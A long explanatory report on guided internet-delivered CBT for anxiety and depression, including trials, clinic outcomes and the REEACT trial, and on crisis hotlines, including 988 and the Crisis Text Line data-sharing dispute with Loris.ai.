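A guided course resembles a self-help book with a tutor. *Internet-delivered psychological treatments* (Andersson, Titov and colleagues, 2019) describes programs with the equivalent of 150 pages of text, which patients read on a secure website alongside videos, quizzes and homework. The content comes from ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Anxious patients practise exposure, facing what they fear in planned steps, and depressed patients practise behavioural activation, gradually returning to rewarding activities.

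The course starts with an assessment. *From Research to Practice* (Titov, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure at MindSpot, a clinic at Macquarie University in Sydney that treats adults throughout Australia. Patients register online or by telephone and fill in a detailed questionnaire, and then a therapist contacts them to discuss their symptoms. They can choose ICBT, a referral to another service, or information on managing by themselves. The Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Stockholm also interviews patients face to face to diagnose them.

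Patients then work through the modules in order. MindSpot's courses have five lessons over eight weeks. At a hospital clinic in Bergen, Norway, the depression course has eight modules, and the courses for panic disorder and social anxiety have nine each. *Predicting the path to guided ICBT success across referral pathway* reports that each module takes about 45 minutes, but that patients spend 7 to 10 days on it because they need time to practise. An early Swedish program for panic disorder taught patients what panic is, how to slow their breathing and how to question frightening thoughts. Patients also practised bringing on the bodily sensations they feared, went to places they had been avoiding, and planned for relapses.

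The therapist gives feedback on homework, answers questions and encourages patients who fall behind, usually in writing. In research trials this takes about 10 minutes per patient each week, compared with 45 minutes for a traditional session. A MindSpot therapist looks after about 50 patients at a time. The messages may affect how well patients do. Andersson and colleagues cite studies in which patients with generalised anxiety improved less when therapists were lenient about unfinished homework, and depressed patients improved more when therapists wrote affirming replies. These correlations do not prove that the messages caused the difference.

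MindSpot's patients complete symptom questionnaires every week, at the end of the course and three months later. Many get temporarily worse halfway through, when they start using the techniques in daily life, and therapists have to learn to expect this. A quarter of MindSpot's users report suicidal thoughts and 2.4% disclose plans. Therapists need to assess risk by telephone or in writing, and to know which emergency services are near a patient who may live on a remote island. Titov and colleagues found that they needed stronger safety procedures than in their clinical trials, because the clinic's patients had more severe and complex problems.

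### From the first trials to public clinics

Dutch researchers began studying Interapy, a web-based treatment with a therapist, in the mid-1990s. *From research to routine care* (Vernmark, Buhrman and colleagues, 2024) traces the Swedish history back to an early trial of online self-help for headache. Half of the participants improved by a clinically significant amount, but many others dropped out. In 1999 Uppsala University Hospital began offering an internet course for tinnitus, which was still running 25 years later.

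A randomised trial for panic disorder followed in 2001. When Swedish researchers first tested internet treatment for social anxiety in 2003, they added two group sessions because they thought patients needed a therapist present during exposure. Later trials left out the sessions and still found that the treatment worked. So before health services offered the courses widely, researchers had tested whether patients could do without meeting a therapist.

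Stockholm's health service began testing internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy (ICBT) in 2002. In a first study of 22 patients with panic disorder, 94% no longer met the diagnostic criteria after treatment. Bergström, Andersson and colleagues then compared ICBT with group therapy in a randomised trial of 113 patients (*Internet-versus group-administered cognitive behaviour therapy for panic disorder in a psychiatric setting*, 2010). Outcomes did not differ significantly, and ICBT took much less of the therapists' time. By then the Internet Psychiatry Clinic had been a permanent service for three years. By 2018 it had treated more than 5,600 people, most of them self-referred.

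Sweden's 21 regions run their own health services, and in late 2015 they gained a shared national platform for internet treatment. In January 2024, the platform had 1,023 active therapists and almost 6,000 courses of treatment under way for anxiety, depression and insomnia.

MindSpot opened in 2013, after its founders won a competitive tender for three years of funding from the Australian government. It is free to patients. Most users come mainly for an assessment, and at least a third have never spoken to a health professional about their symptoms. The Online Therapy Unit in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan started in 2010 on a federal research grant, and the provincial health ministry began providing stable funding in 2015. The American television clinics of the 1970s found no one to take over their funding when their grants ended.

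### What clinicians doubted

Therapists doubted that brief written contact could help patients as much as conversation, or that they could form a good working relationship with someone they never met. Titov and colleagues found that even therapists who knew the research tended to expect poorer results at first, and sometimes conveyed this to patients. The therapists were often surprised by how attached patients became to them online.

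In several studies that Vernmark and colleagues reviewed, Swedish therapists found face-to-face therapy a more powerful experience than ICBT. They thought ICBT was more structured, saved time and was less draining, but made it harder to build a relationship with patients. Many therapists wanted a blended format, with some sessions in person, and so did patients. A survey of health authorities, care providers, patient groups and other organisations in eight European countries found strong support for blended treatment too. Organisations in countries where digital services were more established, including Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, had more favourable views of ICBT alone. Familiarity may have improved attitudes there, or those countries may have adopted ICBT early because attitudes were already favourable.

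Therapists who have used internet treatment sometimes still doubt it. Knapstad and Smith (2026), in *Guided internet-based treatment for anxiety and depression in Norwegian primary care*, surveyed 41 therapists before a trial and found that 83% had already used the program with some clients. On a five-point scale, the therapists gave guided internet treatment an average of 2.8, slightly below the midpoint, both for its appeal to them personally and for its suitability for their patients. During the trial, they rated their relationships with patients in the program as significantly worse than those with patients in usual care, but the patients' ratings of the relationship over the first six weeks were about the same in both groups.

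*Implementation of internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy within community mental health clinics* surveyed 22 therapists and 11 managers in Saskatchewan. Both groups viewed the therapy positively, but managers agreed more strongly that the evidence was good and that trying the course on a small scale had been useful. All of them worked in clinics that had already adopted the therapy, so the survey did not cover the profession's sceptics.

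### Guided ICBT compared with face-to-face therapy

Andersson (2023), in *Innovating CBT and Answering New Questions*, reports a meta-analysis of 31 trials that directly compared internet-delivered CBT (ICBT) with face-to-face CBT across 16 conditions. The average difference was an effect size of 0.02, which is practically zero. An earlier version with 20 trials found 0.05. For anxiety, *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Disorders* found an effect size of 0.72 for ICBT against waiting lists. The difference between ICBT and face-to-face CBT was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

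These averages have weaknesses. Knapstad and Smith point out that most trials aimed to detect a difference and did not set a non-inferiority margin in advance. Many were small or recruited volunteers from the public, and some compared ICBT with group therapy, which may work less well than individual therapy. A Cochrane review summarised by Andersson and colleagues rated the evidence on anxiety disorders as low quality.

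Knapstad and Smith designed their own trial to fill this gap. Between 2021 and 2023, 390 adults with anxiety or mild to moderate depression took part at six Norwegian primary care services. The researchers assigned 155 of them to an online program with short weekly support sessions, mostly by telephone, and 235 to the services' usual care, which was individual therapy for 78% of patients. They set the margin at an effect size of 0.30.

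After six months, the program group did slightly worse, by 0.11 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.40 worse to 0.19 better for depression, and from 0.43 worse to 0.04 better for anxiety. Both intervals extended past the margin, so the trial could not show that the program was non-inferior, but both also included zero, so it did not show that the program was inferior. Only about half of the patients completed the six-month questionnaire, which added to the uncertainty. Therapists used exposure and other practical techniques less often with the program group, which may explain why the gap was wider for anxiety.

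Therapists spent an average of 144 minutes on each patient in the program, compared with 266 minutes in usual care. At those rates, 100 hours of therapists' time would be enough for about 42 patients in the program but only 23 in usual care. A health service with long waiting lists could reasonably accept a slightly smaller benefit per patient to treat many more people. A patient who could have either treatment immediately would have less reason to choose the program.

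### How much the therapist adds

Unguided programs have a small average effect. Andersson and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled the individual records of 3,876 people with symptoms of depression from 13 trials and found an effect size of 0.27 against control groups. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* found an effect size of 0.31 in 34 trials, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers excluded the trials most prone to bias and corrected for unpublished results.

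Guided programs usually have larger effects than unguided ones, but their trials may have used different control groups, so direct comparisons are more informative. Those comparisons suggest that guidance matters more for some people than for others. *The Contribution of “Individual Participant Data” Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* describes an analysis of individual participants' records that compared guided ICBT, unguided ICBT and control groups. Initial severity of depression mattered most to how much guidance helped, and people with mild depression did about as well without it. For anxiety disorders, *Internet psychotherapeutic interventions for anxiety disorders* found in 10 studies that more intensive therapist contact was significantly better, but only marginally.

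In one trial, depression improved more often without guidance from clinicians. Mehta, Nugent and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for chronic health conditions*, assigned 90 people to a course with guidance from a team of clinicians and 88 to the same course alone. At the end, 76.5% of the self-guided group had a clinically significant improvement in depression, compared with 49.2% of the guided group. The researchers had not expected this. Patients guided by a team may have had a weaker relationship with any one clinician, so the result may not apply to courses with a single therapist.

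The newest trial of an unguided course, *Examining an entirely self-guided transdiagnostic internet-delivered intervention 'in the wild'* (Dear, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), excluded very few applicants and randomised 390 adults to an eight-week course with automated emails or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 21% in the course group and 5% on the waiting list, and anxiety symptoms fell by 19% and 8%. But only 53% of participants completed at least four of the five modules.

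Guided courses keep more patients than unguided ones, but fewer than face-to-face therapy. In 24 studies of depression that Andersson and colleagues cite, 65% of guided ICBT patients finished the whole treatment, compared with 85% of face-to-face patients. In 18 studies of guided ICBT for depression, 3.4% of treated patients got worse, compared with 7.6% of patients in control groups.

### Results in ordinary clinics

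Clinics that treat everyone who qualifies usually cannot run a control group, so they compare patients' symptoms before and after treatment. *Australian Digital Mental Health Services for Anxiety and Depression* (Bassilios, Scurrah and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three government-funded services that had offered care to more than 282,000 people. The results below are for treatment with a clinician's support.

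| Service | Who supports the patient | Completed supported treatment | Improvement (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindSpot | The service's own clinicians | 65% | 1.42 |
| Mental Health Online | Trainee psychologists at the service | 57% | 0.95 |
| THIS WAY UP | The patient's own health professional | 49% | 1.04 |

The lower completion rate at THIS WAY UP may mean that outside clinicians follow up less than a service's own staff. But the services defined completion differently, and THIS WAY UP charged a small fee before 2019. Self-directed treatment at Mental Health Online produced a smaller improvement of 0.59.

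*Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults*, which pooled studies from ordinary clinics, warns that before-and-after figures overestimate the benefit of treatment because they include recovery that would have happened anyway. Bassilios and colleagues therefore compared the three services' before-and-after figures with those for other forms of care, and found that supported online treatment did about as well as most of the face-to-face and telephone services. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the patients may have differed between services.

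Sweden's national register for internet treatment, SibeR (*The Swedish National Quality Register for internet-based psychological treatment*), tracks diagnostic assessments, availability, completion and outcomes. In the records that Vernmark and colleagues cite, 47.8% of patients who started a course improved, meaning that their main symptom score fell by at least 30–40%. This is respectable for routine care, though about half did not improve that much.

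### Beating the Blues and the REEACT trial

England recommended computer therapy before it had independent evidence. In 2006 its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) cautiously endorsed Beating the Blues, a commercial eight-session program for depression, and called for an independent evaluation as a priority. In 2009, before that evaluation had produced results, a new NICE guideline endorsed any computerised cognitive behavioural therapy program that met its quality criteria as an initial treatment for depression. The favourable trials of Beating the Blues and of MoodGYM, a free Australian program, had come from the programs' developers.

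The independent evaluation was the REEACT trial, which Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues reported in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (BMJ, 2015). They recruited 691 depressed adults from 83 general practices in England. They randomly chose 210 to be offered Beating the Blues and 242 to be offered MoodGYM, while the other 239 had only usual care from their family doctor (GP). Patients offered a program also had usual care, and technicians telephoned them each week to encourage them and solve computer problems.

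The main question was how many patients would still score 10 or more on a 27-point depression questionnaire after four months.

| Still depressed | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual GP care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| 12 months | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| 24 months | 42% | 34% | 39% |

Neither program significantly reduced depression at four months. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of still being depressed were 1.19 times as high with Beating the Blues as with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88), and 0.98 times as high with MoodGYM (0.62 to 1.56). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the odds, and both intervals excluded a benefit that large. A smaller benefit remained possible, particularly since 24% of patients had dropped out by four months. MoodGYM had a significant advantage at 12 months but not at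 24 months. Beating the Blues, a commercial program, did no better than MoodGYM, which was free.

The median patient completed two of the eight Beating the Blues sessions or one of MoodGYM's six. Of those who started, 18% finished Beating the Blues and 16% finished MoodGYM. Patients said that it was hard to keep logging in while depressed and that they wanted more clinical support. Gilbody and colleagues concluded that low use was the main reason for the result, and that the health service should reconsider buying and promoting such programs.

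Defenders of guided ICBT can argue that REEACT did not test it, because the technicians did not explain CBT in detail or go through patients' homework, and patients answered only about three calls on average. Gilbody and colleagues agreed that their findings did not apply to programs with much more guidance. But they had matched or exceeded the support that the National Health Service (NHS) usually offered, to find out whether the treatment worked as patients actually received it. REEACT is therefore strong evidence against the service that England was providing, but much weaker evidence about the one in Stockholm.

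Trials in Swedish primary care partly support the defenders' argument. In a trial of 945 people with mild to moderate depression, the Stockholm clinic's therapists delivered a tailored course that worked better than usual care and about as well as exercise. But a smaller trial, with 90 patients at 16 primary care centres, found no significant difference between ICBT and usual care, even though psychologists and psychotherapists gave the support. In England, Gilbody and colleagues later compared more and less guidance directly, and *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* reports that the group with more guidance had less depression at 4 months but not at 12. Therapist support seems to make success in primary care more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

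England kept internet therapy but tested versions with more support. Knapstad and Smith describe two later trials in the NHS's talking therapy services. In one, guided ICBT for depression and anxiety worked better than a waiting list. In the other, guided ICBT for social anxiety did about as well as face-to-face therapy and used 6.45 hours of a therapist's time per patient, while face-to-face therapy used 15.8.

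### What the successful clinics had in common

*ICBT in routine care* (Titov, Dear and colleagues, 2018) compared five established clinics, one each in Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Canada and Australia. All were free or cheap for patients. Clinicians assessed everyone at the start, and patients then had 10 to 20 minutes of therapist support each week. Each clinic monitored the quality of care, patient safety, therapists' performance and data security. The clinics also published their outcomes, which showed large improvements and few patients getting worse.

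The clinics that required a face-to-face assessment treated fewer people and had fewer patients from remote places. *A Comparison of Self-Referral and Referral via Primary Care Providers* studied MindSpot, which accepts self-referrals, and a similar service in Western Australia that takes patients only from health practitioners. The second service had more older, male and unemployed patients, but outcomes were good at both.

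The therapists were mostly licensed professionals or supervised trainees, and many still saw patients in person. *Therapists' Professional Roles in Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes 15 Norwegian specialist clinics where most therapists spent 20–50% of their time on ICBT and the rest on ordinary outpatient work. Patients therefore had someone who was professionally responsible for their care, and ICBT did not threaten to replace the clinicians who delivered it.

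The five-clinic study included no clinics that failed, so it cannot show which of these features were necessary. Many of its researchers also worked at the clinics they described. The comparison with REEACT makes regular support from a clinician the most plausible necessary feature, but England's program also differed in other ways, including who the patients were and how they came to be offered it.

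### Why adoption stayed uneven

Countries that adopted ICBT early generally had a public body willing to pay for the whole service, including the therapists. Denmark's digitisation agency included ICBT in a national telemedicine plan in 2012, and a publicly funded clinic opened in 2014 and became part of routine care the next year, according to *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adult Depression and Anxiety*. *Tailored implementation of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* describes 12 sites in nine countries, from Germany to Kosovo, with different laws, funding, referral routes and amounts of human support. A course that had worked in one country could not simply be copied to another, because someone still had to decide who would refer patients and who would pay for the therapists' time.

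Good trial results did not keep a service open, even in Sweden. Vernmark and colleagues note that studies in ordinary clinics usually do not lead to a lasting service, and give the example of a psychiatric clinic in southern Sweden where 27 patients did well. Procurement rules also required regions to buy programs for the national platform from companies or develop their own, so a university's program could not go straight from a successful trial into use.

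ICBT made up only 14% of the CBT provided by primary care centres in one Swedish study. Staff blamed lack of time and money, old habits and poor organisation. Centres that offered ICBT were more confident that the technology would work and that they could refer patients smoothly than centres that did not offer it. One region provided ICBT through both a specialist team and therapists at ordinary health centres, who delivered it alongside their other work. Patients at the ordinary centres improved slightly more (an effect size of 0.23), but the specialist team was better at recording results in the national register.

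Many patients also prefer to see a therapist. In Knapstad and Smith's trial, more than half of the eligible people who did not take part refused because they did not want guided internet treatment. The proportion who declined ranged from 25% to 67% across sites, which suggests that how staff present the treatment may affect whether patients accept it. The treatment is also a poor fit for some people, including those who are in a life crisis or struggle with computers. Most Swedish trials enrolled well-educated people who were comfortable with technology, and excluded people with serious suicidal thoughts or current substance abuse, so there is the least evidence for some of the patients clinics find hardest to treat.

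## How did crisis text lines gain standing, and what did a data-sharing dispute change?

In Sweden's internet therapy clinics, a licensed therapist was usually responsible for each patient. Crisis lines have relied heavily on volunteers without a clinical licence, so they had to earn trust mainly through training, supervision and shared rules. Telephone crisis lines had developed these practices over half a century before Crisis Text Line opened in 2013.

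### Volunteers on the telephone

Chad Varah, an Anglican priest in London, founded the Samaritans in 1953 as a telephone service for people thinking of suicide. He meant to do the counselling himself, while volunteers kept visitors company in the waiting room. Many visitors felt better after talking to a volunteer and no longer needed to see him, so within months he handed the listening to the volunteers.

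The psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow opened the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center in 1958 with the psychiatrist Robert Litman, and the center later trained volunteers to answer its telephones. *Evaluating the Experience of Teen-to-Teen Crisis Line Volunteers*, which cites the founders' work, describes hotlines as one of the oldest ways to help someone already in a suicidal crisis.

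Clinicians had reasons to doubt volunteers, since an untrained listener might not realize that a caller had already taken an overdose, or say something that made matters worse. Supporters could answer that few clinicians were available at three in the morning and that many callers mainly needed someone to listen. Neither side could easily prove its case, because callers were often anonymous and a center seldom learned what happened after they hung up.

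### Listening in on the calls

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) set up a national network of certified local call centers in 2001, and researchers evaluated it from the start. Some listened to live calls without taking part, a method called silent monitoring. Brian Mishara and colleagues used it on calls to the 1-800-SUICIDE network for studies published in 2007, and found that helpers often failed to ask whether callers were thinking of suicide. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more encouraging finding from the research, that callers did better when helpers were supportive, made good contact and worked through the problem with them.

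In a 2007 study of eight centers, other researchers interviewed suicidal callers again after two or three weeks. Callers reported less hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die at the end of the call than at the beginning. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again. The best predictor of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour was the strength of a caller's intent to die at the end of the call, which a helper could learn only by asking.

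In 2007 the network, by then called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, adopted common standards for assessing risk. Counselors had to ask callers about suicide and, if a caller was suicidal, explore the desire to die, the capability to act on it, the intent to do so, and anything that held the caller back, such as family. Some centers also began to phone suicidal callers again after the crisis. In a 2018 study that Gould and colleagues cite, 80% of the people interviewed believed these follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

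### 988 and the evidence on deaths

In July 2022 the number 988 replaced the Lifeline's ten-digit one, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required that people be able to text it as well as call. More than 200 local centers answer. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the government spent more than $1.5 billion on the expansion and that contacts more than doubled.

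Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 of the centers in 2020 and 2021, before the number changed. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, which was on average 13 days earlier. The study had no control group, and counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services. Of those they did invite, 23% refused to be contacted, and the researchers could not reach or persuade many others. People who felt a call had gone badly may have been less willing to discuss it.

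Earlier research on crisis lines had similar weaknesses. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to a line for American veterans. Of those calls, 84% ended with the problem resolved or the caller referred to local care. The review rated the study at high risk of bias, and a referral does not show that a caller got better.

Vishal Patel, a clinical fellow at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues looked at deaths instead. In a study published in *JAMA* in April 2026, they used earlier trends to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024. They projected 39,901 deaths, but 35,529 occurred, which was 4,372 fewer. Suicides might have fallen for reasons unrelated to 988, so the researchers also compared groups that probably used the line to different degrees.

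| Group | Rise in answered calls | Suicides compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, whole country | — | 11.0% fewer |
| Ages 15–34, ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146% | 18.2% fewer |
| Ages 15–34, ten states with the smallest rise in calls | 24% | 10.6% fewer |
| Ages 65 and over | — | 4.5% fewer |

They found no similar fall among young people in England, which had not introduced a comparable line in those years. These comparisons make it more plausible that 988 saved lives. But young people also died by suicide far less often than projected in the states with the smallest rise in calls, where the lines answered only about a quarter more. Some of the national fall therefore probably had other causes, or the projection was too high. The 7.6-point gap between the two groups of states is better evidence for 988 than the national total, though states that promoted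 the number may also have expanded other mental health services.

Public funding has given crisis lines a standing that volunteers alone could not, but it has also made them dependent on political decisions. In July 2025 the Trump administration closed 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ youth, which had accounted for about 10% of contacts. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a Senate hearing that his department was working to restore it (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). His 2027 budget request kept 988's funding at $534.6 million, for an expected 11 million contacts. Patel and colleagues cited an estimate that funding was too low to meet demand in nearly half of the states.

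### How Crisis Text Line works

Crisis Text Line is a nonprofit that started separately from the Lifeline. According to its *Research & Impact*, few people believed at the time that a text-only service would work. But texting suited many young people. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* is based on interviews with young adults who had had suicidal thoughts. One participant hated phone calls and had worried about being overheard at home. Texting let them reread a message before sending it and stop without feeling guilty about hanging up. Participants also complained of generic replies.

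People in distress who text Crisis Text Line at 741741 receive a link to its terms of service. An algorithm then scans their messages for signs of imminent danger and moves those who seem most at risk to the front of the queue. The organization's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* calls the algorithm "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk. That figure is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms, because an algorithm that flagged every texter would also identify everyone at risk.

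*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the volunteers who answer texts receive 30 hours of interactive online training in building rapport, calming a conversation, assessing risk, solving problems with the texter and making a plan. Salaried mental health professionals watch the conversations as they happen. Volunteers assess suicide risk in four steps, asking whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, a plan, the means to carry it out, and an intention to act within 24 hours.

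Software also prompts the volunteers. Nancy Lublin, the service's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, said in a 2015 TED talk that a message containing "numbs" and "sleeve" was a 99% match for self-cutting, so the program would suggest questions to ask. The volunteer still decided what to write. Software had a much larger role in Tessa, the chatbot that remained after an American eating-disorder charity closed its helpline in 2023.

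If a texter is in immediate danger and will not agree to a safety plan, staff can call the emergency services. The organisation calls this an "active rescue". *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of research on crisis help, found that text services, like telephone lines, generally treat this as a last resort. On the telephone Lifeline, emergency services were involved in 43% of calls from people at imminent risk, according to a 2016 study that Gould and colleagues cite. Rescue limits the anonymity that draws some people to texting. One young adult in the interview study felt more comfortable because the person replying would not know where to send help.

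### What 85,877 texters said

Gould and colleagues were the first to study whether texters thought the service worked. Crisis Text Line gave the researchers anonymised surveys and volunteers' reports for conversations between October 2017 and October 2018. In that year, 380,850 people had a conversation of at least ten messages about their own problems, and 85,877 of them (22.5%) answered at least the first question of an optional survey sent straight afterwards.

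| Answer at the end of the conversation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The conversation was helpful | 86.5% |
| More hopeful | 37.8% |
| Less depressed | 27.6% |
| Less overwhelmed | 39.5% |
| Less suicidal (suicidal texters only) | 46.1% |
| More suicidal (suicidal texters only) | 5.1% |

Nearly a quarter of respondents skipped the questions about feelings, and the percentages count them as not having improved. Among suicidal texters who answered, about 60% felt less suicidal and about 7% felt more suicidal.

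The low response rate matters more. The researchers adjusted for 237 pieces of information about each conversation, including its length and the words texters used, and this barely changed the make-up of the sample. But some people may have ignored the survey because they were disappointed, which such data might not reveal. The 74,289 people known to have found the conversation helpful were about 20% of everyone eligible. The service also did not survey anyone who needed an active rescue, so the results leave out the most dangerous emergencies.

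The survey had no control group, so some texters might have felt better even without the service. It also did not follow texters after the conversation, although the telephone studies had shown that suicidal thoughts often return within weeks.

Texters' opinion of the volunteer was more closely related to the results than anything else the researchers measured. Of those who strongly agreed that the volunteer was genuinely concerned for them, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. The volunteer's concern may have helped, but a texter who felt better for any reason might also have judged the volunteer more kindly. Among suicidal texters, 10.3% of those with more than ten conversations in the year felt more suicidal at the end of the conversation, compared with 3.9% of those with only one. Gould and colleagues recommended better referrals to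 ongoing care for the most distressed texters.

Crisis Text Line and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention funded the study. One of the seven researchers worked for Crisis Text Line, and three sat on its advisory boards without pay. The researchers disclosed all of this and reported unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. But nobody independent of the service had yet tested whether it worked better than an alternative.

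### The licence to Loris.ai

Three months into the survey year, Crisis Text Line licensed its conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded to make customer support software. Lublin was chief executive of both. The service thought that techniques for calming people in crisis could also help companies deal with angry customers, and it hoped the business might bring in money for its charitable work.

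In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024), Timothy Reierson reconstructed the early events from archived web pages and public records. He had volunteered for the service from April 2020 to August 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | The service's website tells researchers that it will never share data for commercial use |
| July 2017 | That promise has disappeared from the website |
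| November 2017 | Loris.ai becomes a company |
| January 2018 | Loris.ai receives a licence to use anonymised conversations |
| Early 2020 | Loris.ai last uses the data, according to Crisis Text Line |
| November 2021 | Reierson publishes an open letter about consent and conflicts of interest |
| January 28, 2022 | Politico reports on the arrangement |
| January 31, 2022 | Crisis Text Line ends it |

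The service originally promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever." It later maintained that its relationship with Loris.ai had always been open and public. That could be true even if the service announced the business on its website but didn't tell the people whose messages it used that the earlier promise no longer held.

Crisis Text Line at first defended itself, complaining that Politico had "cherry-picked" facts about its privacy policies, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. In a message to its volunteers, it said that it removed names, addresses, telephone numbers and other identifying details before sharing anything. Loris.ai was the only for-profit partner to receive full anonymised conversations. The message also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, which had called the service "a model steward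 of personal data".

EPIC rejected that defence. It had supported sharing anonymised data with academic researchers, but on January 31 it wrote that using crisis conversations for commercial research "crosses an ethical line" no matter how carefully the service removed personal details (EPIC, 2022). Brendan Carr, a member of the FCC, wrote to both organisations demanding that they stop.

The same day, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the sharing and asked Loris.ai to delete the data. It also promised to make its terms easier to understand. In March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

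The service defended the data sharing on privacy grounds, but many critics objected to its purpose. Removing names makes texters harder to identify, but it doesn't mean they agreed to contribute to a customer-service product. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers to imagine being told, in the middle of a crisis, that a for-profit subsidiary would use their conversation. If some people would stop texting at that point, the data sharing could harm them even if nobody ever identified anyone from the data.

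### The argument over consent

Part of the dispute then moved to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In 2019 the journal had published *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, by Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, which described the service's earlier pilot program for academic researchers. Crisis Text Line cited the article to defend itself the day after Politico's report.

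A 15-member data ethics committee helped write the pilot's strict rules and reviewed applications. Researchers needed approval from their university's ethics board and worked on a remote computer that did not let them copy the data out. They could not use the data for a for-profit venture. Pisani and colleagues warned that very few details can identify a person in a large dataset. These rules did not stop the service itself from later giving a company access on other terms.

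Reierson's commentary appeared in December 2024, and the researchers and the service replied in January 2025. He mainly objected to treating the link to the terms of service, which every texter received, as a way to obtain consent to research. He argued that such consent requires more than accepting terms, especially from people in crisis, some of them children. Volunteers had written half of each conversation, and Reierson did not think they had properly agreed to become research subjects either. He concluded that little except public opinion restrained the service, because its ethical standards were voluntary.

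In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues agreed that the terms could have been simpler. But they pointed out that university ethics boards had to review each project and could consider the consent process and the protection of minors. They added that these boards often decide that using anonymised records does not legally count as research on human subjects. They defended working with technology companies as a way to improve protection and put the data to good use.

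In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, the service's chief executive, Dena Trujillo (2025), wrote that volunteers had always had to accept a policy that disclosed research sharing. Trujillo also wrote that the service had never made money from personally identifiable information or gained financially from sharing data with Loris.ai, and that texters could have their records deleted by texting DELETE. Trujillo disclosed having previously worked at Omidyar Network, which had invested in Loris.ai, but reported never having owned a share of Loris.ai.

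Gunther Eysenbach, the journal's editor, gave its view in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025). He agreed that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent, but considered research on anonymised data acceptable without explicit consent if an ethics board had weighed the risks. He thought the service's biggest mistake may have been promising never to share data commercially and then changing its policy. Eysenbach had a personal interest, as founder and part-owner of the company that had published the disputed article.

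Ethics board review is a weaker safeguard than the replies suggest. When Gould and colleagues studied the 85,877 surveys, one university's board exempted the project, and another decided it was not human-subjects research requiring its review. Both decisions were ordinary under American rules, and they mean that a project can satisfy its ethics boards without anyone closely examining what texters understood.

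Consent is particularly difficult for a crisis line because people have to understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Danah Boyd, a former chair of the service's board, admitted knowing "darn straight that no one would read" the terms. Texters also had little freedom to refuse, since Trujillo confirmed that they must accept the policy to use the service. The service was right to worry that a long explanation before the first reply could drive away someone in danger. It could have asked for permission afterwards, when it already sent an optional survey, but most people would probably have ignored the request, leaving researchers with far fewer and less representative conversations. People who confide in a commercial AI chatbot during a crisis face a similar problem.

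### Who had to declare an interest

Reierson also objected that the 2019 article did not mention Loris.ai, which had been operating for months when the researchers submitted the paper. The article did discuss creating a separate company to share data for research, but reported that the service had decided against it. Several authors had also sat on the service's advisory boards without listing this as an affiliation.

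Pisani and colleagues replied that the pilot had ended before Loris.ai existed, that their article dealt only with noncommercial research, and that nobody on the data advisory board had known about the company. They did not consider unpaid advice to a nonprofit a conflict of interest, and an appendix had listed the committee's members. The journal held that such roles should be declared and published a correction in December 2024, but it found no intent to deceive and no grounds for retraction.

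The chronology supports parts of both accounts. Loris.ai could not have influenced the design of a pilot that was already over. But readers in 2019 were considering the service as a model of ethical data sharing, and would have wanted to know that it had since licensed conversations to a company. If the outside advisers also did not know about the licence, as they stated, the ethics committee could not have prevented it. The service had set up the committee to advise on academic research, and its executives kept the power to make other agreements.

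### After the dispute

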